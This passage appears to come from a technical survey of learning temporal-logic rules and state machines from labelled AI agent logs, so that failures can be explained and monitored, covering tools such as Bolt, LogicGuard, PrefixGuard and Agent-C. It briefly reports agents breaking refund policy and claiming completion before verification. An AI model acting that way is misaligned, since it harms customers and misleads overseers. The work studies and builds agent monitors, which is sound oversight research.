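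The first formula describes a breach of the shop's policy. The second is true if only confirmations come between the first step and the refund. The third is true if every event before the refund is a lookup, except the one immediately before it, which can be anything. The seven traces give no reason to prefer the first, so a learner returns whichever formula it reaches first. The tie depends on how one measures size. Roy and Huang count "not verify" as a single symbol, which gives the policy formula a size of 3 and makes it smaller than the other two.

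### Searching with a SAT solver

Neider and Gavran find the smallest formula with a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for settings of true-or-false variables that satisfy a long list of constraints. For a given size *n*, some of the variables record which event or operator occupies each of the formula's *n* positions and how the positions connect. Other variables record whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each trace. For "(not verify) U refund" and the run P2, those would be:

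| Part of the formula | lookup | verify | confirm | refund | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not verify | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (not verify) U refund | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The constraints require each row to follow from the rows above it according to the meaning of its operator, and the last row to start with 1 for every failure and 0 for every pass. The program tries size 1, then size 2, and so on until it finds a solution, which gives a smallest formula. A developer can then use the solver to look for another formula of the same size, which would reveal a tie like the one above.

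Neider and Gavran tested their solver on artificial traces of ten steps each. It often ran out of time on samples with more than about 200 traces, or 2,000 steps in total, so they added a faster method that learns formulas from small subsets of the traces and combines them in a decision tree. With its best settings, this method finished all 192 test samples in an average of 21 seconds, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large.

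Neider and Gavran also used the solver to explain a real failure. In a protocol that lets a group of computers elect a leader, one order of messages made the computers commit to different leaders. The solver took 20 traces of that order and 20 of a successful one, with 12 propositions, and learned a formula meaning that computer 1 had not received a message from computer 2 before committing. The formula has the same form as "(not verify) U refund". It pointed to the cause, but they say the exercise still took considerable manual effort.

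### Enumerating formulas and combining them

The table's rows of zeros and ones also make it quick to try formulas one by one. Bathie and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts with the rows for single events and builds every larger formula from smaller ones. It calculates each new row with a few operations on whole rows. For X, it only shifts the row one place to the left.

The algorithm saves more work by discarding any formula whose rows match those of an earlier formula on every trace. In the shop's sample, every run ends with "close", so "F close" has the same rows as "true", and the algorithm keeps only one of them. This never prevents it from finding a solution for the recorded traces, but the two formulas could still differ on a new run that crashes before closing.

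Even so, the number of formulas makes it hard to go far beyond size 8. Bathie and colleagues' tool, *Bolt*, stops there and searches for a combination of the formulas it already has, using only "and" and "or", a problem they call *Boolean set cover*. This stage uses only the first digit of each row, which shows whether the formula is true of the trace. Bolt keeps the 100 formulas of each size that classify the most traces correctly, combines them into larger ones and repeats. If it finds no solution this way, it splits the failures or the passes into two halves, solves each half and joins the answers.

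This suits collections that contain more than one failure mode. Suppose some of the shop's failures are unverified refunds and others are double refunds. A formula for both is

((not verify) U refund) or (F (refund and X F refund)).

The formula has size 11, too large to enumerate directly, but its two halves have sizes 4 and 6. A reader can also read the halves as two separate rules. However, Bolt no longer guarantees a smallest formula once it starts combining formulas.

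Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet, until then the best tool for ordinary processors, on 15,595 tasks with a 60-second limit each. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70 percent of the tasks, and its formula was no larger than Scarlet's in 98 percent of cases. The table shows the totals and three of the ten types of task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt |
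|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Events in a fixed order, joined by U | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| A set of events in any order | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| One trace against many near-copies of it | 500 | 3 | 304 |

The last row matters to anyone who pairs failures with nearly identical passes, because such pairs make the search much harder, even though they rule out the most wrong formulas. A GPU version of the enumeration algorithm solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks it could attempt, and Bolt solved 10,259 of them. The GPU version can't handle traces of 64 steps or more.

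Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, designed Scarlet without the U operator, so it can't return "(not verify) U refund". That limitation matters more here than its speed. Scarlet would have to separate the shop's runs in some other way, perhaps as "the second step is a refund, or the second is a confirmation and the third a refund". That formula is true of all three failures and none of the passes, but it is nearly as bad a rule as "X refund". In exchange, Scarlet reports a separating formula as soon as it has one and keeps looking for smaller ones. In the main tests, whenever it ran out of time, it had already found a formula.

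### Breaking ties with distinguishing queries

The quickest way to choose between tied formulas is to find a trace on which they disagree and ask someone to label it. For example, "(not verify) U refund" is true of the trace lookup, lookup, refund, close, because nobody verified the customer. "X (confirm U refund)" is false of it, because the second step is a lookup. Anyone who knows the policy will label this trace a failure, which eliminates the second formula.

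"lookup U (X refund)" is also true of this run, so it survives. The run lookup, verify, refund, close rules it out, because the run is plainly acceptable and the surviving rival is true of it, while the policy formula is false of it. A better first question would have been confirm, lookup, refund, close, which is also a failure. Both rivals are false of that run, so it would have ruled them both out at once.

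Roy and Huang turn this into a general method:

1. Somebody labels a few traces (ten in the experiments).
2. The learner lists every formula up to a chosen size that fits the labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace on which the two disagree. If there is no such trace, the formulas are equivalent, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
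4. Otherwise, the person labels the trace. Either answer eliminates the hypothesis or the rival, and usually many other formulas as well.
5. The learner repeats steps 3 and 4 until no distinguishable rival is left.

The person never needs to read a formula, which is the main attraction for a developer whose policy experts don't know logic. On 20 target formulas over three propositions, the learner identified every target, using an average of 16.2 labelled traces, including the first ten, even though the list of candidates could contain millions of formulas. Choosing traces that split the remaining candidates evenly reduced the average only to 15.7.

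The learner could stop too early if it compared its hypothesis with only three rivals at a time. With one ordering of the rivals, it found the target in just 64 of 100 runs. Correct natural-language hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", reduced the number of labelled traces needed by up to 16 percent. Incorrect hints did no lasting harm if the learner used them only to order the rivals, but if it used them to exclude formulas, it succeeded in only 54 to 74 percent of runs.

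The labels in these experiments came from a program that had the target formula and made no mistakes. The learner also started with a size limit just one above the target's size. A real policy expert will sometimes be unsure, especially if the answer depends on something the events don't record, such as the refund amount. Some invented traces may also be impossible, for instance if the refund tool requires an order number that only a lookup provides. Roy and Huang's method can restrict the questions to feasible traces, but only with a complete map of which events can follow which, and few agent developers have one. A simpler option is to search unlabelled recordings for a run on which the tied formulas disagree.

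### Tolerating wrong labels and wrong steps

Several learners cope with wrong labels by accepting a formula that misclassifies a small share of the traces. Raha and colleagues define the *loss* as the share of traces that a formula misclassifies, and look for the smallest formula whose loss is at most a chosen threshold. They ran Scarlet with thresholds of 1, 5 and 10 percent and found it faster than an earlier noise-tolerant tool, but the comparison did not measure whether the formulas were right.

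The threshold has to be chosen carefully because a learner can't distinguish a wrong label from a rare failure. In the running example, a tolerance of one run in seven allows "X refund" again, which misclassifies only F2 and is smaller than any of the correct candidates. With 1,000 runs and a threshold of 5 percent, the learner can return a formula that misses all 30 cases of a failure mode.

Unbalanced samples make the problem worse. If only 40 of the 1,000 runs are failures, the formula "false", which flags nothing, has a loss of 4 percent and a size of 1, so the search selects it. The developer can avoid this by sampling equal numbers of failures and passes, or by setting a separate loss limit for each group.

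A trace can be wrong even when its label is right, because the labeller gave a step the wrong event. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, replace each trace with a group of possible versions that differ from the recording in at most *k* true-or-false values. The learned formula must fit at least one version from each group, except for a permitted share of groups. In their tests, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did.

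The approach would allow for a labeller mistaking the "verify" step in P1 for "confirm", which changes two values (one proposition becomes false and another true). It wouldn't help if the labeller skipped the step, because all the versions have the same length. The groups also grow quickly: a trace with 50 steps and five propositions has 250 values, so there are 251 versions within one change and 31,376 within two. The more versions there are, the more likely it is that a wrong formula fits one of them.

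### Restricting the form of the rule

A developer often knows what kind of rule would be useful before seeing any results. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, let the user set requirements for the formula, such as which events it must mention or which operators it may contain. The user can also choose a quantity to maximize or minimize.

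Their main example is a program in which two processes must never enter a critical section of code at the same time. From a correct trace, an ordinary learner may return a formula meaning only that the first process starts at its first line. This formula fits the trace but is useless, and more traces won't help because every run starts there. The researchers instead asked for a formula of the form "G A", where A has no temporal operators and mentions the critical sections as much as possible. The learned formula meant that the two processes are never in their critical sections together, which is the property that matters.

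For the shop, requiring the formula to mention "verify" would eliminate both alternatives to the policy formula. Banning X is also reasonable, since rules about exact positions are often accidents of a small sample, but it isn't enough on its own. Without F2 in the sample, the shortest formula that avoids X is "lookup U refund", which misses runs like F2. Constraints also build in the developer's expectations. A developer who requires a rule about verification will get one, even if the runs failed for another reason.

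### Having a language model propose formulas

The learners above know nothing about what the events mean. A language model does, and may guess at once that verification matters more than the position of a lookup. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use one model (GPT-4.1) as the agent and another (o3-mini) as a critic that reads the agent's past runs and writes temporal-logic rules. Each rule has the form

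G (condition → X (action allowed or forbidden)).

In the video game Minecraft, one rule forbids the agent from crafting a wooden pickaxe if it already has one. The critic may write a rule only if the rule's condition occurred in the run. It draws on error messages from the environment, wasted or repeated actions, and situations where the existing rules left the agent with no legal move. Ordinary software then checks every action the agent proposes. If an action breaks a rule, the agent has to choose another.

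On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47 to 72 percent. In Minecraft, where the agent had to mine a diamond from scratch, the share of failed actions fell from 23 to 4.5 percent. The average number of actions needed fell from 45.5 to 35.8, although each method had only five runs. With the rules, a weaker planner that had never obtained even a wooden tool reached the diamond in all five runs.

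The household figure probably overstates how well the rules generalise. The critic worked only on failed tasks, for up to two rounds, so the 72 percent appears to include tasks that the agent retried using rules drawn from its own failures on those same tasks. The unaided agent might also have completed some of them with extra attempts. Testing the rules on new tasks would show how much of the gain remains.

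LogicGuard also doesn't check proposed rules against passing runs. It deletes a rule once the agent has tried to break it too many times. That makes sense for rules about efficiency, which may be wrong, but it would be dangerous for the shop, because if an agent kept trying to pay unverified customers, LogicGuard would eventually delete the rule that stopped it. A developer could keep the critic but replace the deletion step with a check of each proposed formula against all the labelled traces, much as Zhong and colleagues score natural-language descriptions.

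According to Gokhale and colleagues, the most common reason for failure in the household tasks was that the propositions weren't expressive enough. For example, there are 24 ways to put four plates into four boxes, one in each. If each pair of plate and box has its own proposition, a formula has to cover all 24. A single proposition, "every box contains a plate", would make the rule trivial. Formulas learned by search have the same limitation, so it can be worth adding a proposition such as "this customer is verified" before looking for longer formulas.

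### How well formula learning fits agent logs

The benchmarks for these tools use much shorter traces than agent logs. Bolt's tasks have traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps, with at most 100 traces in each group, while the failed runs in LongRCA Bench averaged 156 steps. To compare formulas, the enumeration algorithm stores one bit per formula for each step of every trace. A million formulas take up about 1.6 gigabytes for 200 traces of 64 steps, but nearly 20 gigabytes for 1,000 traces of 156 steps. Scarlet's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of traces but with the square of their length. In one test, with 200 traces and a formula about three events in a fixed order, it exceeded the 15-minute limit when the traces reached 50 steps.

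A large vocabulary is probably a bigger obstacle. The agent datasets from Cho and colleagues had up to 42 events, while Roy and Huang's artificial tasks had three propositions. A formula of size 7 can contain four event names. For each arrangement of operators, there are 81 ways to choose those names from three events and 2.56 million ways to choose them from 40. A developer with 40 events therefore can't expect to reach size 8, as Bolt does on its benchmarks, and should first cut the vocabulary to the events that could plausibly matter. A template miner's ranked list is a good source for these.

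The most important difference is that each benchmark task starts from a known formula. Bathie and colleagues generate traces that satisfy the formula and traces that violate it, so a separating formula exists and every label is correct. Neither is guaranteed for agent failures. If an agent followed the right steps and then gave the customer a wrong figure, the order of events won't reveal the failure. A learner will still return a formula if it can, since almost any two groups of traces can be separated, but the formula will be long or fit a coincidence in the traces. Some failed and successful runs may also have identical sequences, which no formula can separate.

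Chance fits are also more likely than with templates, because the learner may try millions of formulas instead of thousands. The shuffling test for templates works here too, with the size of the learned formula as the score. If shuffled labels often give a separating formula as small as the one learned from the real labels, the latter is weak evidence of a real pattern.

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have learned LTLf formulas from a large collection of labelled agent failures. LogicGuard is the closest in subject, but a language model writes its formulas, without a check that they separate failures from passes. The leader-election study learned a separating formula from labelled failures, but it used only 40 traces of a conventional program, from two schedules. How often a short formula can separate agent failures from passes is therefore an open question.

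Until somebody answers it, formula learning is best suited to a narrow question about one failure mode. A developer might take 30 failures with the same code and 30 passing runs of the same tasks, keep about ten events, and ask for every formula of the smallest size instead of one. Those 60 runs, at 30 steps each, would total 1,800 steps, which even the 2018 solver could usually handle. If a handful of formulas tie, labelling a few more traces will often settle the choice. If no formula below about size 8 separates the failures from the passing runs, the group probably contains several failure modes, some wrong labels, or a fault that the chosen events don't capture, and the developer should go back to reading the transcripts.

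## Learning state machines from traces

A temporal formula expresses one requirement, while a *state machine* describes whole runs. It has states, including a start state, and links between them labelled with events. To check a run, a program begins at the start state and follows the link for each event in turn. If a state has no link for the next event, the machine rejects the run. The shop's policy needs only two states, "not yet verified" and "verified". The event "verify" leads from the first to the second, and only "verified" has a link for "refund". The current state is the machine's only record of earlier events, so a learned machine can express the policy only if it uses different states for these two situations.

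### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Most learning methods start from a *prefix tree*, which has a separate state for every different beginning of a run. P1 and P3 both begin with verify and then lookup, so they share the states for those steps before branching. The tree for the four passing runs has 13 states. It rejects all three failures, but it also rejects every new run, even those that follow the policy, such as lookup, verify, refund, close. The program generalises by merging states, and the methods differ in which merges they allow.

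| Method | Merges two states if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| k-tails | The same sequences of up to *k* events can follow both | Runs without labels, and a choice of *k* |
| RPNI | The merged machine still rejects every failing run | Passing and failing runs |
| Alergia | Later events follow both with similar frequencies | Many runs without labels, and a tolerance |

With *k* set to 1, k-tails merges states that have the same possible next events. This reduces the shop's tree to 8 states, but the machine still accepts only the four recorded runs. Alergia merges states whose next events have similar frequencies, and it allows a smaller difference as the number of visits to a state grows. It produces a *Markov chain*, a state machine with a probability on each link.

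RPNI uses failing runs as counterexamples, and this labelled data avoids the obstacle in Gold's theorem. Applying RPNI by hand to the shop's seven runs, with events in alphabetical order, gives a machine with two states. The table shows where each event leads.

| State | lookup | confirm | verify | refund | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Start | Verified | no link | Start |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | no link | Start | Start |

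The program keeps "Verified" separate because merging it with the start would make the machine accept F1. Anyone can read the policy from the table, along with two rules that are accidents of the small sample: the machine requires a new verification before every refund, and it rejects a run in which the agent verifies the customer twice in a row.

### Merging by the last event

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho and colleagues use a much simpler test, merging two states if the same event led into both. The machine therefore has one state per event, plus a start state. On their twelve datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build.

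On the same data, RPNI left between 382 and 63,897 states, but the test was unfair because RPNI received no failing runs as counterexamples and usually hit a two-minute time limit. EDSM, a related method that also relies on counterexamples, merged everything into one state that accepts any run. For τ²-bench's airline tasks, k-tails needed 38 states with *k* = 1 and 732 with *k* = 2, compared with 18 for the last-event machine. Alergia came closest to the last-event machine in size, with one to six times as many states.

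The small machines could follow at least 99.7 percent of the average new run, and they rejected at least 99.9 percent of runs with shuffled events. They clearly capture something about order, but only between neighbouring events. The table shows the machine for P1 to P4 without a filtering step that drops most links seen only once, because that step would remove many of the links in such a small sample.

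| Last event | Events that can follow |
|---|---|
| None (start) | verify, lookup |
| verify | lookup, confirm |
| lookup | verify, confirm, refund, close |
| confirm | refund, close |
| refund | close |
| close | none |

This machine accepts F1, because P1 also went from "lookup" to "refund" and from "refund" to "close". It accepts F2 for similar reasons. It rejects only F3, and only because no passing run had "verify" straight after "refund". After the agent looks up an order, the machine's state doesn't record whether verification happened. The machine also rejects the acceptable run lookup, verify, refund, close, because no passing run had "refund" straight after "verify". A list of permitted neighbouring pairs would contain the same information.

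Skipped steps, such as a forgotten identity check, are therefore harder to catch than extra ones. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single event from real τ²-bench runs, the machines rejected 61 to 80 percent of the altered runs, compared with 90 to 96 percent when they inserted one.

### Predicting failure from frequencies

Cho and colleagues built their main machines from both successful and failed runs, so failed runs replay just as well as successful ones. The share of a run that a machine can replay predicts failure no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. The machine alone is not a rule, because none of its links marks an action as forbidden.

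Their predictions rely on what happens at each state. For every run, a program records how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were there and how often errors occurred. It also calculates the *surprise* of each event,

surprise = −log₂ P(event | state),

where P is the share of visits to that state that the event followed in earlier runs. In the shop's last-event machine, one of the four visits to "lookup" led to "refund", so that step has a surprise of 2 bits. Surprise doesn't expose the missing verification, though. F1 and F2 both average 1 bit per event, which lies between P1 (0.90) and P2 (1.12).

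A classifier trained on all these measurements reached an AUC of 0.94 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks and between 0.70 and 0.90 on eight other datasets. The state machine may contribute little to these scores. In a separate comparison on the telecom tasks, a small neural network reached 0.962 using only event counts, run length and the variety of events, and 0.969 using measurements taken at each state.

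The researchers also pooled τ²-bench runs from four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and built one machine from them. It could replay every model's runs, but this was almost inevitable because merging never removes a path. In a better test, they built machines from one model's runs and replayed another's, and these machines followed 96 to 99 percent of the average run. The order of steps seems to depend more on the tools and tasks than on the model. Failure prediction transferred less well, with the average AUC falling from 0.877 to 0.786. A developer who changes models could probably keep the machine but should retrain the predictor.

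Separate machines built from successful and failed runs sometimes differ. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the success machine had 9 states and the failure machine had 25. However, about 84 percent of the runs had failed, and the 16 extra states were rare variants of tool output, so the larger number of failed runs may explain much of the gap. On τ²-bench, the two machines were identical.

### Loops and detours in ATLAS's Markov chains

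In the ATLAS study, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied Alergia to the labelled runs of their security-testing agent. Each state in the resulting Markov chains combines a type of action with the type of result it produced. The chains contain loops, as well as branches where the agent's next step depended on what it had just learned.

In one scenario, the agent often issued a malformed command after a routine information-gathering step. This dead end came from the language model's mistake, not from the difficulty of the task. Later, after finding a route that would work, the agent took it immediately only 30 percent of the time and otherwise kept exploring. Every path in the chain eventually reached success, so these detours wasted steps without causing failure. The percentage is rough because it comes from only 20 runs. The researchers acknowledge that the chain does not explain why the agent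 hesitated, but a developer can use it to find which part of the transcripts to read.

### Merging by the risk of failure

Cho and colleagues ignore outcomes when they merge states. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, merge states that carry a similar risk of failure. They first train a small neural network on labelled runs. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run will fail within a set number of further steps, such as three. During training, it also learns to sort steps into a limited set of events. A program then builds a prefix tree from those events and merges states *u* and *v* if their failure rates *r* satisfy

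|*r*(*u*) − *r*(*v*)| ≤ 1.36 × (1/√*n*(*u*) + 1/√*n*(*v*)),

where *n* is the number of visits. The states that follow them must pass the same test. With 100 visits each, states with failure rates of 10 and 35 percent can merge, because the permitted gap is 27 points. With 10,000 visits each, the gap shrinks to 2.7 points. A rare but dangerous situation can thus disappear into a safer one for lack of data.

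The first version of the paper, from May 2026, used a method like RPNI and produced machines of 151 and 187 states on two of its four test sets. The September version merges states by risk, and its machines average between 5 and 32 states. Huang and colleagues measure how well the scores rank risky moments with *AUPRC*, the average precision of the alarms as the threshold is lowered. On τ²-bench with the three-step horizon, guessing would score 0.09, the share of moments that precede a failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.40 as a judge on a sample, compared with 0.64 for the state machine and 0.70 for the neural network. Across all the test sets and horizons, the machines achieved an average of 91 percent of the network's score.

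A good ranking does not guarantee usable alarms. The researchers set each threshold so that at most about 10 percent of successful runs should trigger an alarm. The table gives averages over three training runs with the three-step horizon. A failure counts as caught only if the alarm came before the final step.

| Test set | States | Failures caught by network | Failures caught by machine | False alarms from network | False alarms from machine |
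|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 14 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 18 | 96.4% | 96.3% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 10 | 74.1% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 24 | 51.4% | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |

The WebArena machines never raised an alarm because a machine with so few states has only a few possible scores. Between 11 and 46 percent of successful runs passed through the riskiest state, so even an alarm for that state alone would have exceeded the limit. On τ²-bench, the machine's alarms also came late, with an average of 13 percent of the run remaining, or about two steps out of 15. That may be enough to stop a final payment but not to redirect the agent.

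### From a machine to a rule

A person can look for a rule by comparing how often failing and passing runs use each state or link. In the shop's seven runs, the link from "lookup" to "refund" appears in two failures (F1 and F3) and one pass (P1). Forbidding the link would miss F2 and wrongly flag P1. Reading those three runs from the beginning shows that only P1 has an earlier "verify", which suggests the formula "(not verify) U refund". The machine only helps the person decide where to look, and the person still has to find the condition it leaves out.

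Cho and colleagues found two main ways that SWE-agent's runs failed. Some agents got stuck in a loop of edits, while others submitted incorrect work early, after about 29 steps. A simple rule based on how much a run repeats itself flagged 45 percent of the failures, and 96 percent of the runs it flagged had failed. That precision is less impressive given that 84 percent of all runs failed. The rule also might not work elsewhere, because on WebArena the successful runs looped more than the failed ones.

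Once a person has a candidate formula, a program can check it on the machine. The program pairs each state of the machine with a state of a small monitor for the formula, then uses the frequencies on the links to calculate how often runs should break the formula. Huang and colleagues wrote six LTLf rules by hand, using names they had given to the learned events, and tested them this way.

| Rule | Failed runs that break it | Successful runs that break it |
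|---|---|---|
| **τ²-bench** | | |
| No change before a detailed lookup | 34.5% | 9.3% |
| No two changes without a lookup between them | 35.3% | 6.3% |
| Never three changes in a row | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| **Terminal-Bench** | | |
| Never two format warnings in a row | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| At most two format warnings in total | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| No claim of completion before verification | 11.6% | 2.1% |

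The machine predicted the overall rates in new runs to within about one percentage point. The best rule concerns two changes without a lookup. About 74 percent of the runs that broke it failed, compared with 34 percent of all runs, but it covers only a third of the τ²-bench failures.

That rule also restored information that merging had lost. One state had an estimated failure risk of 13.8 percent. When the researchers split its visits by the rule, the risk was 9.8 percent if the run was in order, 15.8 percent if a lookup was due, and 30.8 percent if the run had already broken the rule. Using the split states raised the AUPRC, excluding final steps, from 0.457 to 0.510. On Terminal-Bench, adding the rule about consecutive warnings made almost no difference.

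The names of learned events can be misleading. In one run that broke the τ²-bench rule, the two supposed changes were restarting a phone and testing whether it could send picture messages. The network had put both steps in the same event, although a test changes nothing. For τ²-bench's retail tasks, the researchers avoided this problem by writing five more rules about the recorded tool calls and replies. One allows the agent to change an order only if the order's last confirmed status permits it. They derived these rules from 94 failures and then audited 359 runs that included those failures, so the audit doesn't show how well the rules work on new cases.

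A violation found on the machine may also never have happened. The shop's last-event machine comes from four runs that all obey the policy, yet it contains the path lookup, refund, close, which breaks the policy. That path joins the start of P2 to the end of P1. Huang and colleagues therefore confirm each violation against a recorded run, and a developer should do the same before treating it as a failure.

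### How many states a person can read

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced two of their Markov chains, with 57 and 41 states, to seven states each to make them easier to read. In one case, the program kept only the shortest paths to success. In the other, it removed unlikely links and merged each group of states that formed a loop into a single state. Merging can hide important details, and one of the merged groups included a step that was important to the agent's success. The researchers have not yet tested whether users understand the models.

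Extra states may add little information. When Huang and colleagues made the merging test stricter on SkillsBench, the machines grew from about a dozen states to between 80 and 167, but AUPRC changed by less than 0.03. The larger machines produced more usable alarms, though. At the original setting, 13 of 24 machines never raised one, compared with one of 24 at the strictest setting.

A small state machine shows some kinds of failure better than others. Reviewers compared the paths of 500 failed runs through the machine with the runs' transcripts. Repeated, unsuccessful repairs usually appeared as a loop or a move between states, and the machine failed to show them in only 3 of 119 cases. In 70 of the 113 cases where the agent fixed one problem but left another unsolved, the path did not separate the finished work from the unfinished work.

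Machines also grow quickly when they have to track several independent facts. Tracking whether the customer is verified takes two states, and adding whether a manager has approved the refund brings the total to four. Ten such facts can take 1,024 states, while ten separate rules take ten lines. A machine of about ten states is probably small enough to read as a whole. One with 25 to 40 states is more useful for finding which part of a transcript to read, and with hundreds of states, a developer can realistically only query the machine with formulas.

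## What the rule languages cannot express

A learner can return only rules that its language can express. If no short formula separates the shop's failures from its passing runs, more traces may not help, because the difference may be in something the event names don't include, such as a card number. A richer language solves this for some kinds of failure, but others need better labels or an experiment.

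### What LTLf can define

Each LTLf formula defines the set of traces that make it true. Hans Kamp's 1968 theorem began a line of work showing that temporal logic and first-order logic define the same sets of traces. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi gave the result for finite traces in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). A first-order formula here can refer to "some step" or "every step", to the event at a step, and to which of two steps came earlier. The shop's failure becomes "there is a step with a refund, and no earlier step has a verification".

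These sets are also known as the *star-free* languages. You can build them from single events by joining sequences end to end and using "or" and "not", without an operation for "repeat this any number of times". The failing runs have a stretch without "verify", then a refund, then anything. The opening stretch needs no repetition operation because it can be written as "not (anything, verify, anything)".

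### Counting

"The run contains an even number of retries" is not star-free, so no LTLf formula expresses it. To see why, consider traces in which every step is a retry. At any step of such a trace, whether a formula is true depends only on *n*, the number of steps left. For every formula, the answer stops changing once *n* is large enough:

- A single event name is either true for every *n* or false for every *n*.
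- "Not", "and" and "or" combine parts whose answers have already stopped changing.
- X A has the answer that A had with one step fewer, so it settles one step later than A.
- A U B is true if B is true now, or if A is true now and A U B is true from the next step. Once A and B have settled, there are three cases. If B is true, A U B is true. If both are false, it is false. If only A is true, A U B keeps the answer it had with one step fewer, so it never changes again.

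F and G are shorthand for formulas with U, so the argument applies to them too. But "an even number of retries" never settles, because it is true for two retries, false for three, true for four, and so on.

Whether an agent calls a tool an even or odd number of times matters when the tool works as a switch, though it rarely matters for retries. If one tool both freezes and unfreezes a customer's bank card, an agent that should leave the card as it found it must call the tool an even number of times. A state machine with two states can check this, but it is simpler to have the labeller record whether the card is frozen after each call. The rule then only has to compare the first and last steps.

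LTLf can express "at most *k* retries", but the formula grows with *k*. For one retry it is

not F (retry and X F retry),

which has size 7. Each additional permitted retry adds four symbols, so the general size is 4*k* + 3, or 11 for two retries and 43 for ten. Even two retries therefore exceed Bolt's enumeration limit of 8. A state machine needs *k* + 1 states, and an ordinary program needs one counter and a limit.

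State machines can recognise any pattern that takes a fixed amount of memory, including ones that repeat every two or three steps. De Giacomo and Vardi's linear dynamic logic gives formulas the same power by adding repetition. Neither can express "the agent closed exactly as many files as it opened", because the number of open files could grow without limit. In practice, every agent has a step limit, so the permitted traces form a finite list. Any such list is star-free, meaning that a formula can describe it without repetition, though the formula would be enormous. The theorems therefore mostly help predict which rules will be short enough to learn and read.

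### Matching data values

Many shops refund only the card that paid for the order. In the event sequences used so far, a refund to that card and a refund to a stranger's card both appear as "refund". If only three cards were possible, a developer could define a proposition for each and write three formulas, but customers use new cards every day. The rule needs variables: whenever the agent refunds order *o* to card *c*, an earlier payment for order *o* must have come from card *c*.

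*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while an agent runs. A rule can mention a tool's arguments, the results of earlier calls, and stored facts such as who owns an order. When the agent proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to generate a different call.

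In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. The formal rule permits a refund if a database check finds that the payment method matches the order, or if the method's identifier contains "gift_card". Although the rule is written in a precise language, it omits the written policy's requirement that the gift card already be in the customer's account.

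On the τ-bench customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised conformance to the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Conformance is 100 percent by design, because a call that breaks a rule never runs. The share of tasks completed within the policy is more informative, and it also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules from the policy documents. They also found that leading language models could translate policies into Agent-C's language, but the system does not learn rules from failures.

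A miner for rules about data does exist. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Beyond the Bools*, learn formulas in *temporal stream logic*, which adds comparisons between values and statements about how values change. Their version works on finite traces in three stages:

1. A program looks at how each recorded number changes from step to step and searches for functions that explain the changes, such as "add 1".
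2. It labels every step with the functions that were applied and the comparisons that were true, such as "the player's position equals the position of hole 1".
3. An extended version of Bolt treats these labels as propositions. It learns one formula for what must always be true and another for what must eventually happen.

The researchers tested the miner on four simple games. In one of them, FrozenLake, a player crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. From two successful and two failed games, the miner produced a rule that the player must reach the goal and never move up. The ban on moving up was an accident of the small sample. The researchers generated a player that followed the rule, and it fell into a hole. Adding that failure to the sample produced a rule that covered only two of the three holes, and adding one more failure produced the correct rule. With 12 successful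 and 12 failed games, the resulting players won all 50 test games, including games on boards with new layouts and sizes. Learning took at most five seconds for FrozenLake and at most 14 seconds for any of the four games.

In the comparison with plain LTLf, where each number was encoded as a row of true-or-false bits, Bolt still found formulas that separated the traces, but they were of the form "eventually, bit 1 of *x* is true". These formulas are short and fit the data, yet a reader could learn nothing from them.

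Nobody seems to have tried this miner on language-model agents. For it to learn the payment-card rule, the developer would have to copy the card into every later step of the trace, because the logic only compares values at the same step. The miner also compares every pair of values of the same type, so twenty such fields give 190 possible equalities, far more propositions than Bolt can combine into long formulas. The miner can't discover constants either, so in blackjack the researchers had to supply the number 17, the total at which a player should stop drawing cards. A shop that requires a manager's approval for refunds over £100 would have to supply the £100.

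When a developer already suspects that it matters whether the two cards match, the easiest solution is to have an ordinary program compare them and output the proposition "refund goes to the card that paid", which any LTLf learner can then use. The richer logic is worth using mainly when nobody knows which values to compare.

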